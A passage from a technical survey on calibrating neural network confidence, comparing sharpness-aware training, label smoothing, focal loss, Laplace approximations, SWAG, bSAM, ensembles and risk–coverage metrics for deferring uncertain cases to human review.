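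The rings fit both explanations. Points near a boundary are harder to separate by a wide margin, so networks trained for the same number of passes would end with smaller logits and a larger $p(1-p)$ when the rings are close.

Saturation might also explain why Tan and colleagues found that SAM lowers sharpness. They tuned weight decay and the learning rate for the ordinary SGD networks, then used the same values for SAM. Weight decay limits the growth of the logits, so their baseline was probably less saturated than an unregularized one, and SAM's effect on the Jacobian could be detected. They also measured sharpness by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, which the other study avoided. The two results don't contradict each other because the studies used different baselines and different measures.

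A fairly easy direct test would be to compare the networks at the same training loss, or to divide each network's logits by a fitted temperature before measuring curvature. Mason-Williams and colleagues instead gave every image network the same 100 passes through the data, so the final training losses could differ widely. If the differences in sharpness disappeared at equal training loss, saturation would be enough to explain them. If SAM networks were still sharper, that would support the explanation based on complexity.

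The distance over which one measures sharpness may matter too. Mason-Williams and colleagues also plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the weights that extended much further from the trained network than their numerical measures did. In these plots the regularized networks often had broader valleys, even where the numerical measures rated them sharper. They see this as a weakness of the plots. It could also mean that the loss around a saturated network is flat nearby but rises steeply further out, because a large enough change to the weights turns many of its confident answers into confident mistakes.

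### How much of the improvement is accuracy

Accuracy rose in most of these comparisons, and that alone lowers the ECE of an overconfident network. As before, dividing test ECE by test error gives a rough check of whether calibration improved beyond this effect.

By this measure, augmentation improved calibration only by improving accuracy. It lowered the ECE of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 18.6% to 7.7%, but the ratio of ECE to error rate changed only from 0.66 to 0.68. At the other learning rates and batch sizes that Mason-Williams and colleagues tried, the ratio was similarly stable, between 0.66 and 0.73 without regularization and between 0.68 and 0.74 with augmentation. Adding SAM to augmentation did lower the ratio. The error rate fell from 11.4% to 9.2%, which would have given an ECE of about 6.2% at an unchanged ratio, but the measured ECE was 1.4%.

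On ImageNet, too, calibration improved more than the accuracy gains would explain. Tan and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy rose by only 0.35 points while its ECE more than halved. ViT-S/16's accuracy rose by about 4 points, and its ECE fell from 9.72% to 1.76%. If ECE had fallen only in proportion to the error rate, it would have been about 8.3%.

On CIFAR-100, weight decay lowered ResNet-18's test ECE from 22.0% to 9.9%, while accuracy barely changed, falling from 53.0% to 52.1%. The network became sharper on all three measures, with the Fisher–Rao norm nearly tripling and relative flatness quadrupling. Accuracy cannot explain this result, which is what we would expect from smaller weights given Granziol's algebra.

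Sharpness doesn't guarantee better calibration. Mason-Williams and colleagues applied weight decay to VGG19, an older image network, at a higher learning rate. Sharpness, as measured by the Fisher–Rao norm, rose from 0.004 to 5.1, but accuracy fell by 3 points and expected calibration error rose from 10.5% to 11.8%.

The relationship between flatness and calibration can even reverse within one dataset. Raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 made an unregularized ResNet-18 flatter and lowered its ECE from 18.6% to 10.9%. Comparing learning rates therefore suggests that flatter networks are better calibrated, while comparing regularizers at a fixed learning rate suggests the opposite. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups differs from the trend across them. Much of the apparent benefit of flatness across learning rates comes from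 higher accuracy, since the ratio of ECE to error was almost the same at both rates.

### Other ways to restrain confidence

Focal loss and label smoothing lower confidence without using curvature, and recent tests show that they can do as well as SAM when tuned for the task. They can also easily lower confidence too much. *Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) compared focal loss with ordinary cross-entropy, averaging over five runs.

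| Network and data | Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy with temperature scaling | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 9.1% | 4.7% | 6.3% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 13.2% | 3.0% | 7.5% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 10.2% | 2.9% | 6.5% |

Focal loss lowered test ECE each time, but temperature scaling lowered it more. With ResNet-110, focal loss left the network underconfident. The size of focal loss's effect depends heavily on training details. Tan and colleagues report a test ECE of 1.9% for ResNet-56 with focal loss on CIFAR-100 in one experiment and 8.3% in another.

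Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues propose a loss that adds an "unknown" class to the network's outputs and penalizes the network whenever a wrong class gets more probability than the unknown class. In the three settings above, networks trained with this loss had test ECEs of 4.4%, 3.5% and 2.9%, about the same as cross-entropy with a fitted temperature. On Food-101, a set of food photographs, the new loss did better than that baseline, with an ECE of 0.8% against 2.3%. The method doesn't need a separate calibration step after training, though its settings still need tuning on validation data.

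Temperature scaling on top of this loss made calibration worse. On Food-101, the ECE rose from 0.8% to 7.3%. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues attribute this to temperature scaling being designed for overconfident networks. But a fitted temperature can also be 1 or lower, so a good fit shouldn't much harm a network that is already calibrated. Minimizing cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a lower ECE, but an increase this large suggests a problem with how they fitted or restricted the temperature.

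Two training methods that give similar calibration on clean test data can differ a great deal on other data. Tan and colleagues compared SAM with a margin-based version of label smoothing, using ViT-S/32 on ImageNet and one run per method. On clean images, label smoothing had a test ECE of 2.2% and SAM 2.5%, compared with 11.6% for ordinary training. On three kinds of corrupted image, label smoothing had ECEs of 11.8%, 12.6% and 8.6%, while SAM had 7.3%, 7.8% and 3.2%. However, SAM's accuracy on the corrupted images was also about 4 points higher.

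Engineers can also average a network's weights over the course of training, which adds almost no computation when the network is used. Granziol tested a method of this kind but did not measure calibration. Another option is an ensemble, which averages the outputs of separately trained networks. When Tan and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, test ECE was 5.8% for one SGD network, 3.2% for one SAM network, 1.8% for an ensemble of five SGD networks, and 1.1% for an ensemble of five SAM networks. The SGD ensemble was better calibrated than the single SAM network, but it needs five times the computation for every answer.

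When an ensemble averages its networks' outputs, its top probability (its confidence) is never greater than the average of the networks' top probabilities. An ensemble of individually calibrated networks can therefore be underconfident. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* reports that tuning weight decay, temperature and stopping time for the ensemble as a whole generally matches or improves on tuning them for each network separately.

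## Using curvature to estimate uncertainty for each input

Training with SAM can bring a network's average confidence closer to its accuracy. But choosing which 200 of 1,000 cases to review requires a score that differs between cases, and a single sharpness value for the whole network is the same for every case.

Combining curvature with the Jacobian at a new input gives an uncertainty score for that input. The Hessian describes how firmly the training data fix the weights in each direction, and the Jacobian $J(x)$ describes how strongly the logit for input $x$ depends on each direction. If the logit depends mainly on directions that the data barely fix, other weights that fit the training data equally well could give a different answer for $x$.

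### The linearized Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation turns this idea into a variance. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) traces its use in neural networks to David MacKay's work in 1992. The method starts by assuming that, before training, each weight has an independent Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. (Here $\lambda$ is the precision of this prior distribution, not an eigenvalue.) If $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy loss on training example $i$, Bayes' rule gives

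$$\log p(\theta\mid\text{data})=-\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

Ordinary training with weight decay searches for a peak of this function, $\theta^*$. The slope there is zero, so a second-order Taylor expansion leaves

$$\log p(\theta\mid\text{data})\approx\text{constant}-\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top(H+\lambda I)(\theta-\theta^*).$$

This is the logarithm of a Gaussian density with mean $\theta^*$ and covariance $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Here $H$ is the Hessian of the loss summed, not averaged, over the training examples, so more data generally reduce the uncertainty. The exact Hessian can have negative eigenvalues, which could produce negative variances. Most implementations therefore use the Gauss-Newton matrix, which for two classes is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)J_i^\top J_i$.

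The next step converts uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about a logit. Near $\theta^*$ the network is roughly linear in its weights:

$$z(x,\theta)\approx z(x,\theta^*)+J(x)(\theta-\theta^*).$$

A linear function of Gaussian weights is Gaussian too, so the logit has mean $z$ and variance

$$v(x)=J(x)\,(H+\lambda I)^{-1}J(x)^\top .$$

The final confidence is the average of the sigmoid (the two-class softmax) over this distribution. That average has no exact formula, but a standard approximation is

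$$\text{confidence}\approx\text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{z}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right).$$

For an input with $z=3$, the confidence depends on the variance as follows.

| Variance $v$ | Divisor | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 4.09 | 0.68 |

The divisor acts as a temperature that differs between inputs. If $v$ were the same everywhere, the method would reduce to ordinary temperature scaling and wouldn't change how two-class cases rank by confidence, so any improvement in ranking has to come from differences in $v$. For example, softmax gives an input with $z=3$ more confidence than one with $z=1.5$ (0.95 against 0.82). If their variances are 40 and 1, the corrected values are 0.68 and 0.78, so the first input goes to review before the second.

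Using the Gauss-Newton matrix already implies linearizing the network because, as *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains, that matrix is the exact Hessian of the linearized network. Earlier work drew weights from the Gaussian and ran the original network with them, which often gave poor predictions. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) illustrated the reason with a two-weight model in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*. The Gaussian is symmetric while the true distribution of plausible weights is skewed, so some draws land where the original network is extremely wrong. Predicting with the linearized network avoided this failure and worked much better on several classification datasets.

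### Why flat directions raise uncertainty

Let $u_i$ be the eigenvectors of $H$ and $h_i$ their eigenvalues. Then

$$v(x)=\sum_i\frac{(J(x)u_i)^2}{h_i+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=1$, the uncertainty estimate includes the logit's full squared dependence on a direction with zero curvature, but only a hundredth of it for a direction with curvature 99.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (Miani, 2026) illustrates this with a straight line, $f(x)=\theta_1x+\theta_2$, and a single observation at $x=1/3$. Raising the slope by 3 and lowering the intercept by 1 leaves the prediction at that point unchanged, so the loss is flat in this direction. The observation adds no information about this direction, and the variance along it stays at its prior value. But the same change moves the prediction at $x=3$ by 8. If the prior variance is 1, the prediction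 has a variance of about 6.4 at $x=3$ and almost none at $x=1/3$.

This reverses the usual view that flatness is a good sign. The two views are compatible because flatness is a property of the training loss. Neighboring weights may still give different predictions for a new input, and $v(x)$ estimates how much those predictions differ. A flat network's confidence could therefore be accurate on average but deserve little trust on a few unusual inputs.

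Applying a Laplace approximation to a network trained for flatness may lower its confidence too much. A flatter network has a wider spread of plausible weights, so the approximation lowers its confidence more, even if that confidence was already accurate. In a small logistic regression problem in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes* (Möllenhoff and Khan, 2022), SAM alone was overconfident, but a Laplace approximation around the SAM solution was underconfident.

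### Saturated outputs and rescaled weights

A direction can also be flat because the network is very confident on its training data. The factor $p(1-p)$ then drives $H$ toward zero even if the data determine the weights well. For example, a model might have a single weight, 1,000 training examples, $J=1$ for every input and $\lambda=1$.

| Training confidence | $H$ | Variance $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90 | 0.011 |
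| 0.988 | 12 | 0.077 |
| 0.9999 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

The variance grows more than 80-fold although the data stay the same. When $H$ vanishes, $v(x)$ becomes $\|J(x)\|^2/\lambda$, so the curvature no longer separates directions that the data constrain from those they don't, and $\lambda$ alone sets the overall size of the correction. That correction may happen to offset the network's overconfidence, but it can just as easily be too large.

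Miani proposes a version that depends less on the size of the curvature. It gives a direction zero variance if the training data determine it and the full prior variance otherwise. If the columns of $U$ are the sharp directions, the score for an input is

$$\|J(x)\|^2-\|J(x)U\|^2 .$$

The score is the squared length of the part of the input's gradient that lies outside the sharp directions. Shrinking all of $H$ by the same factor leaves the score unchanged. In practice the eigenvalues fall off gradually, so an engineer still has to decide how many directions count as sharp. Miani reports state-of-the-art calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs, but on ordinary test images this version of the method barely changed the network's confidence. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, average confidence was 0.938 before and 0.937 after, while accuracy was 0.897 both times, so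 the network stayed overconfident.

Another problem is that rescaling the weights can change the confidence even when the network's function stays the same. The two-weight ReLU network from Dinh and colleagues' argument computes the same function with weights (1, 2.2) as with (0.1, 22). With $\lambda=1$ and $x=1$ as the only training example, the Laplace variance at $x=1$ is 3.8 for the first version and 10.9 for the second. Both versions have a logit of 2.2 there, but the first has a confidence of 0.80 and the second 0.72. They differ because rescaling changes the curvature along with the Jacobian but leaves the prior term $\lambda I$ fixed.

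Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, measured this effect by rescaling a trained Fashion-MNIST network in 20 random ways. All 20 versions had identical outputs, but after a Laplace approximation their predicted probabilities differed by as much as 0.26. Pal and Rai propose rescaling every hidden unit to a standard balance between its incoming and outgoing weights before fitting the approximation, and doing so removed the differences.

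Balancing the weights before applying the approximation also improved calibration in a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, but calibration remained poor. The standard approximation alone left the network badly underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.526 and an accuracy of 0.774. Balancing raised the average confidence to 0.643 and cut the test ECE from 24.8% to 13.0%.

### Cheaper approximations

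For a large network, $H+\lambda I$ is too large to store or invert, so practical methods simplify it. The simplification that takes the least computation treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain and holds the others fixed. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the last-layer versions as the most practical. Pal and Rai found that a last-layer approximation lowered a 50-layer residual network's average confidence on CIFAR-100 from 0.90 to 0.81, close to its accuracy of 0.79. A fitted temperature might have achieved the same, but they did not report one for comparison.

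A last-layer approximation doesn't account for the possibility that the earlier layers might have learned different features. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) criticizes common simplifications of the Hessian for giving zero variance to the directions they discard, which makes the result overconfident. This flaw is serious in a low-rank approximation because it keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and discards the flat directions, which should have the most variance. A low-rank method can avoid the problem by giving the discarded directions the prior variance, as Miani's score does.

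The diagonal approximation keeps one variance per weight and ignores how weights can compensate for each other. Kronecker-factored approximations (KFAC) are a compromise that treats each layer separately and represents its curvature as a product of two smaller matrices. According to *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022), this reduces the memory for a layer with $D$ inputs and $G$ outputs from on the order of $D^2G^2$ to $D^2+G^2$. For 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that means storing about two million numbers instead of a trillion. Miani notes that KFAC has no known guarantee on its error.

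An even simpler score uses only the squared length of the gradient, $\|J(x)\|^2$, and ignores curvature. Miani's straight-line example shows what the shortcuts can lose. The table uses a prior variance of 1 and an observation with noise variance 1/900.

| Input $x$ | Full Laplace variance | Diagonal approximation | Squared gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1/3 (the observation) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1.11 |
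| 1 | 0.40 | 0.011 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 6.40 | 0.090 | 10.00 |

The observation fixes only a combination of slope and intercept. The diagonal version treats both as known, so it understates the variance at $x=3$ by a factor of about 70. Both shortcuts also assign a lower variance to $x=0$ than to the one input where the answer is known.

Such errors may matter less in classification. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) compares the squared gradient length with uncertainty estimates from Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower but much more faithful way to sample plausible weights. On six classification problems, the gradient score consistently followed these estimates, and a Laplace approximation added almost nothing. On a nonlinear regression problem, the Laplace approximation was substantially better. The classification problems included toy tasks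 such as separating spirals, so the result may not carry over to large networks. Still, anyone proposing a method that computes curvature should show that it improves on the gradient score.

An engineer can get nearly the same score without computing a gradient by adding random noise to the weights. If every weight receives independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the logit's variance is about $\sigma^2\|J(x)\|^2$ for small $\sigma$. The engineer can run the network several times with different noise and send the inputs whose logits vary most to a reviewer. This method shares a weakness with the gradient score, because it flags inputs whose logits depend strongly on any weights, including weights that the training data determine precisely.

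### SWAG

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian), which Wesley Maddox and colleagues introduced in 2019, gets its spread of weights from the path of training. After ordinary training, SGD continues at a constant learning rate, and the method records the weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$ after each epoch. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, write the resulting Gaussian as

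$$\theta\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\bar\theta,\ \tfrac12(\Sigma_{\text{diag}}+\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}})\right),\qquad \bar\theta=\frac1M\sum_m\theta_m .$$

$\Sigma_{\text{diag}}$ contains the variance of each weight over the recorded epochs, and $\Sigma_{\text{low-rank}}$ captures how the weights moved together during the last $R$ epochs. To make a prediction, the engineer draws several sets of weights, runs the network with each set, and averages the softmax outputs.

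This spread means something different from the Laplace covariance. SGD moves the weights only in directions where the training loss has a gradient. Without weight decay, it would never move along the flat direction in the straight-line example, so SWAG would assign no variance to the direction where the Laplace approximation assigns the most. As the model saturates and its training confidence approaches 1, the gradients vanish and the weights barely move, so SWAG's spread should shrink while the Laplace spread grows.

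SWAG can leave a model very overconfident. *Humble your Overconfident Networks* (2025) reports that SWAG had an expected calibration error of about 6.5% on CIFAR-10 and 19% on CIFAR-100, where its accuracy was about 72%. Collecting more samples made almost no difference.

### SAM as a Bayesian method

SAM and Bayesian methods both use the loss around the current weights. A simple Bayesian method fits a Gaussian over the weights, with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$ for each weight, and minimizes the average loss under that Gaussian. Near a minimum, this average depends on the trace of the Hessian, while the highest loss within SAM's radius $\rho$ depends on its largest eigenvalue.

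Möllenhoff and Khan connected the two objectives exactly. They took the expected negative loss as a function of the Gaussian's parameters and replaced it with the tightest convex function that lies below it. After this replacement, the part of the objective that contains the loss becomes

$$\max_\varepsilon\left[L(m+\varepsilon)-\frac{\|\varepsilon\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

This is SAM's maximum, except that it penalizes distance instead of setting a fixed limit on it. Möllenhoff and Khan proved that for every $\rho$ there is a $\sigma$ for which the relaxed Bayesian objective and the SAM objective have the same minimizers, given a suitable adjustment to weight decay. The proof assumes that SAM's perturbation reaches the full distance $\rho$ at the solution. In this sense SAM finds the center of a Gaussian whose width stays fixed. It doesn't estimate which weights are uncertain, so the theorem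 doesn't make an ordinary SAM network's confidence a Bayesian estimate.

Their new method, bSAM, learns those widths. It keeps a precision $s$ for each weight, updates it from the size of recent gradients, and sets the weight's variance to $1/(Ns)$ for $N$ training examples. The uphill step becomes $\rho g/s$, where $g$ is the gradient, so it changes a weight less when the data determine that weight more precisely. Each prediction is the average output over 32 random draws of the weights. The table gives held-out results for a 20-layer residual network trained without data augmentation, with AUROC as the measure of ranking quality.

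| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ECE | AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.6% | 8.4% | 0.878 | 55.8% | 17.0% | 0.811 |
| SAM | 87.5% | 7.1% | 0.891 | 58.6% | 9.9% | 0.827 |
| SWAG | 86.8% | 7.7% | 0.880 | 56.5% | 16.0% | 0.814 |
| Adam | 80.9% | 13.2% | 0.820 | 39.7% | 3.0% | 0.775 |
| bSAM | 88.7% | 1.6% | 0.903 | 62.6% | 3.1% | 0.841 |

On CIFAR-100, Adam and bSAM have almost the same ECE, but Adam ranks errors worst and bSAM ranks them best. AUROC is more useful here than ECE because fitting a temperature could remove many of the differences in ECE, as it did among the SAM variants that Tan and colleagues compared. bSAM improves AUROC over SGD by 0.025 and 0.030 on the two datasets. Ordinary SAM achieves about half of that improvement, and SWAG hardly improves the ranking.

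The advantage shrinks with data augmentation. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, AUROC was 0.869 with SGD, 0.887 with SAM and 0.892 with bSAM. On TinyImageNet, SGD and bSAM were nearly equal, at 0.832 and 0.831. Neither results table includes a temperature-scaled network or an ensemble of separately trained networks.

### What one basin can miss

The Laplace approximation, SWAG and bSAM describe weights around one solution, in a single basin of the loss landscape. The members of a deep ensemble start from different random weights, so each may settle in a different basin and learn different features. If every set of weights near one network gives an input a logit of about 3, with a variance of 0.25, the corrected confidence is still 0.95. But if five separately trained networks give that input logits of 3, 2, 1, −1 and −2, their average probability is only 0.59, and the case belongs near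 the top of the review queue.

An ensemble can have this advantage even within a single basin. In the straight-line example, every training run ends in the same basin but keeps its starting position along the flat direction. If the starting weights have variance 1, the fitted lines' predictions at $x=3$ have a variance of 6.4, matching the full Laplace approximation. The ensemble captures this variance without computing curvature, whereas SWAG misses it.

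Theory gives a similar result for very wide networks, which behave almost linearly. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that, under one choice of prior, the Laplace covariance in such networks always exceeds an approximation to the ensemble's covariance. A single basin can therefore contain enough uncertainty overall. In ordinary networks, the problem is more likely that a description of one basin assigns the uncertainty to the wrong inputs, because it is based on a single set of learned features.

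Separately trained networks can also agree too much. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that networks for graph data, such as molecules, differed little in their predictions. Averaging them helped only slightly, mostly by making predictions a little more accurate. Miani cites evidence that ensembles of larger models are harder to make diverse. An ensemble's usefulness for deferral therefore depends on its members disagreeing about the cases they get wrong.

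### Comparisons with ensembles and temperature scaling

The most thorough recent comparison is by Jordahn and colleagues. They trained each network 30 times on two image datasets, a set of film reviews and a set of molecules. They then added a local spread of weights to each network using SWAG, last-layer Laplace, or a refined Laplace that can be non-Gaussian, and built ensembles of up to 20 networks with and without this spread. The table gives average ranks from 1 (best) to 5. Log score is the average log probability, or log density, that a method assigns to the correct test answer, so it depends on both calibration and how well the method distinguishes cases.

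| Spread around each network | Log score, 1 network | Log score, 20 networks | Test ECE, 1 network | Test ECE, 20 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| None, but averaged weights | 3.5 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| SWAG | 1.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 3.1 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Refined last-layer Laplace | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |

A local spread helps a single network but mostly hurts a large ensemble. Adding more networks improved the log score of every method on every dataset. In ensembles, shrinking the local spread also improved the log score in nearly every case tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One likely reason is that each network's spread was tuned separately, which can leave the ensemble underconfident.

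The local methods did slightly better at recognizing unfamiliar data, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on CIFAR-10. In large ensembles, this advantage came with worse predictions on familiar data. Detecting an unfamiliar dataset is also a different task from detecting errors, since a network can be wrong about a familiar image and right about an unusual one.

Other recent comparisons gave similar but less uniform results. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) found that an ensemble beat SWAG on the main measures for classifying film reviews, while SWAG was competitive at ranking patients in a clinical dataset. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) compared one SWAG model with a combination of 10 on small regression problems. The combination lowered average forecast error from 0.384 to 0.358 on one dataset and from 0.361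 to 0.326 on another.

The Laplace approximation has had some success in choosing individual cases. *Target-Aware Bandit Allocation for Scalable Surrogate Optimization in Chemical Space* (2026) uses uncertainty to decide which molecules to evaluate next from libraries of millions. Laplace gave the strongest or most consistent results when compared with SWAG and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. But the goal was to find promising molecules, not to catch errors, and the comparison did not include an ensemble.

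Much of this work doesn't use temperature scaling as a baseline. Jordahn and colleagues omit it from their main comparison, so some of the benefit for single networks may come only from lowering all their confidence values. A fairer test would fit a temperature to every method and compare AUROC or risk–coverage curves. Rabanser and Papernot's results suggest that ensembles would still have an advantage.

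The single-basin methods don't always need less storage or compute than an ensemble, either. SWAG with $R=100$ stores about as many numbers as 100 separate networks, and Jordahn and colleagues used 200 draws of the weights for each test prediction. In one regression test in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, SWAG used 3.6 times as much storage as the ensemble. Last-layer Laplace adds little memory and needs no retraining, and Jordahn and colleagues suggest it when there isn't enough memory for several networks. When there is, they recommend a larger ensemble without any local spread.

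## Tests of abstention and of changed data

A better confidence score helps a reviewer with a fixed number of hours only if it puts more of the model's errors in the review queue. Most experiments on sharpness and calibration did not measure this. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) notes that calibration studies usually report ECE without examining risk and coverage, while studies of selective prediction (prediction with the option to abstain) don't measure whether the confidence values are accurate. The studies that measured how well confidence ranks errors below correct predictions found that SAM and weight averaging often improve the ranking, while some popular calibration methods make it worse.

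### The risk–coverage curve

Suppose a model answers ten cases and gets two wrong. Sorting all ten by the model's confidence, from highest to lowest, lets us compute the selective risk at every level of coverage.

| Coverage | Confidence of the last case included | Answer | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.99 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 20% | 0.98 | Right | 0 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.96 | Right | 0 | 0% |
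| 40% | 0.93 | Wrong | 1 | 25.0% |
| 50% | 0.90 | Right | 1 | 20.0% |
| 60% | 0.85 | Right | 1 | 16.7% |
| 70% | 0.80 | Right | 1 | 14.3% |
| 80% | 0.72 | Right | 1 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 0.61 | Wrong | 2 | 22.2% |
| 100% | 0.55 | Right | 2 | 20.0% |

Plotting the last column against the first gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it (AURC) is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage:

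$$\text{AURC}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the error rate on the $k$ most confident cases. Here it is 0.131. If both errors were in the last two places, it would be 0.031, the lowest possible value for a model with two errors in ten. The difference, 0.100, is the excess AURC. A clinic that can review two of the ten cases needs only one point on the curve, the 80% row, where the risk is 12.5% with this ranking and zero with a perfect one.

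An error raises the selective risk at its own position and at every lower level of confidence. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses this to write AURC as a weighted count of errors. In a set of ten, an error on the most confident case adds 0.293 to AURC, and an error on the least confident case adds 0.010. AURC therefore depends mostly on confident mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot describe an alternative that multiplies the selective risk at each point by its coverage, so points at low coverage count for less.

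*Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that AURC also mixes ranking quality with accuracy. A model that gets five of ten cases wrong and ranks those five last has a perfect ranking, but its AURC is 0.177, worse than the 0.131 in the example. Excess AURC and AUROC are better for comparing how well two models rank their own errors.

### Better calibration with a worse ranking

Temperature scaling barely reorders cases because the confidence depends only on the gaps $g_k$ between the top logit and those of the other classes:

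$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_k e^{-g_k/T}}.$$

With two classes, the sum has a single term, so the case with the larger gap has the higher confidence at every temperature. With more classes, the closest rival class usually dominates the sum, so few cases change rank and the review queue hardly changes.

Methods that change training can alter the order much more. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested whether calibration methods help detect errors. They trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs per setting, and used softmax confidence as the score. The table gives results for a 110-layer residual network. Mixup trains on blends of two images, with labels blended to match.

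| Training | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AURC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, CIFAR-100 | AURC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.908 | 0.0099 | 0.850 | 0.0939 |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.0151 | 0.840 | 0.0950 |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.0245 | 0.829 | 0.1112 |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.0107 | 0.842 | 0.0966 |

Mixup lowered this network's test ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss lowered it to 1.60%. Neither improved the ranking. On CIFAR-100, mixup did lower AURC for the other three networks, but excess AURC rose in two of them, so their improvement came from higher accuracy.

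Zhu and colleagues explain that these training methods lower confidence on right and wrong answers alike, which brings average confidence closer to accuracy but can erase the differences in confidence between easy and hard cases.

The journal extension, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reports results for temperature scaling on three networks and both datasets. A temperature fitted on validation data lowered AUROC in all six cases, by between 0.002 and 0.018. Even a temperature fitted on the test data raised AUROC by less than 0.003.

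### Why label smoothing hurts abstention

Label smoothing caused the most damage on both datasets. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that it also did damage on larger tasks. They trained a residual network and a vision transformer on ImageNet, and a third network to label the pixels of street scenes, varying only the amount of smoothing $\alpha$. Smoothing sometimes lowered the error rate slightly at full coverage, but as coverage fell, the smoothed networks became worse than the unsmoothed ones. With a 1% limit on selective risk, all the smoothed ImageNet networks had to abstain on almost every image.

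Their explanation starts from the gradient. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, label smoothing adds a downward push on the top logit of

$$\alpha(1-P_{\text{error}})-\frac{\alpha}{K},$$

where $P_{\text{error}}$ is the true probability that the answer is wrong and $K$ is the number of classes. With $\alpha=0.1$ and 1,000 classes, the push is 0.095 when the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, but only 0.050 when that chance is 50%. Label smoothing thus holds back the logits of good answers more than those of doubtful ones.

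Xia and colleagues found a matching pattern in trained networks. Among test answers with the same softmax confidence, a smoothed network had higher top logits on wrong answers than on right ones, while an ordinary network had roughly equal top logits on both. Dividing the top logit by an overall measure of the logits' size uses this difference, and it restored most of the lost ranking quality without retraining. The correction needs labelled validation data to tune one setting, and it did little for ordinary networks.

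Tan and colleagues found similar test ECE on clean ImageNet images for SAM and a form of label smoothing, so ECE alone would not reveal this problem. Training with SAM does not prevent it, since Xia and colleagues used SAM for all their vision transformers.

### Flat minima as a remedy

Zhu and colleagues proposed training for flat minima instead. They reasoned that if small changes to the weights rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one, the network must separate the correct class from the other classes by a wide margin. They therefore expected right answers to have clearly higher confidence than wrong ones. They tested SAM, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), and a combination of the two. SWA averages the weights from different points late in training. The table gives results from the journal version, with ECE measured on test data.

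| Network and data | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.3% | 3.83% | 0.901 | 0.0095 |
| | SAM | 94.8% | 2.55% | 0.942 | 0.0049 |
| | SWA | 94.1% | 1.10% | 0.938 | 0.0058 |
| | Both | 94.4% | 0.45% | 0.941 | 0.0053 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 73.3% | 14.98% | 0.849 | 0.0891 |
| | SAM | 75.2% | 10.24% | 0.861 | 0.0741 |
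| | SWA | 75.6% | 4.40% | 0.867 | 0.0690 |
| | Both | 75.6% | 2.30% | 0.874 | 0.0671 |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 80.8% | 7.10% | 0.885 | 0.0468 |
| | SAM | 81.8% | 5.23% | 0.886 | 0.0424 |
| | SWA | 82.0% | 7.10% | 0.897 | 0.0381 |
| | Both | 82.2% | 5.84% | 0.899 | 0.0370 |

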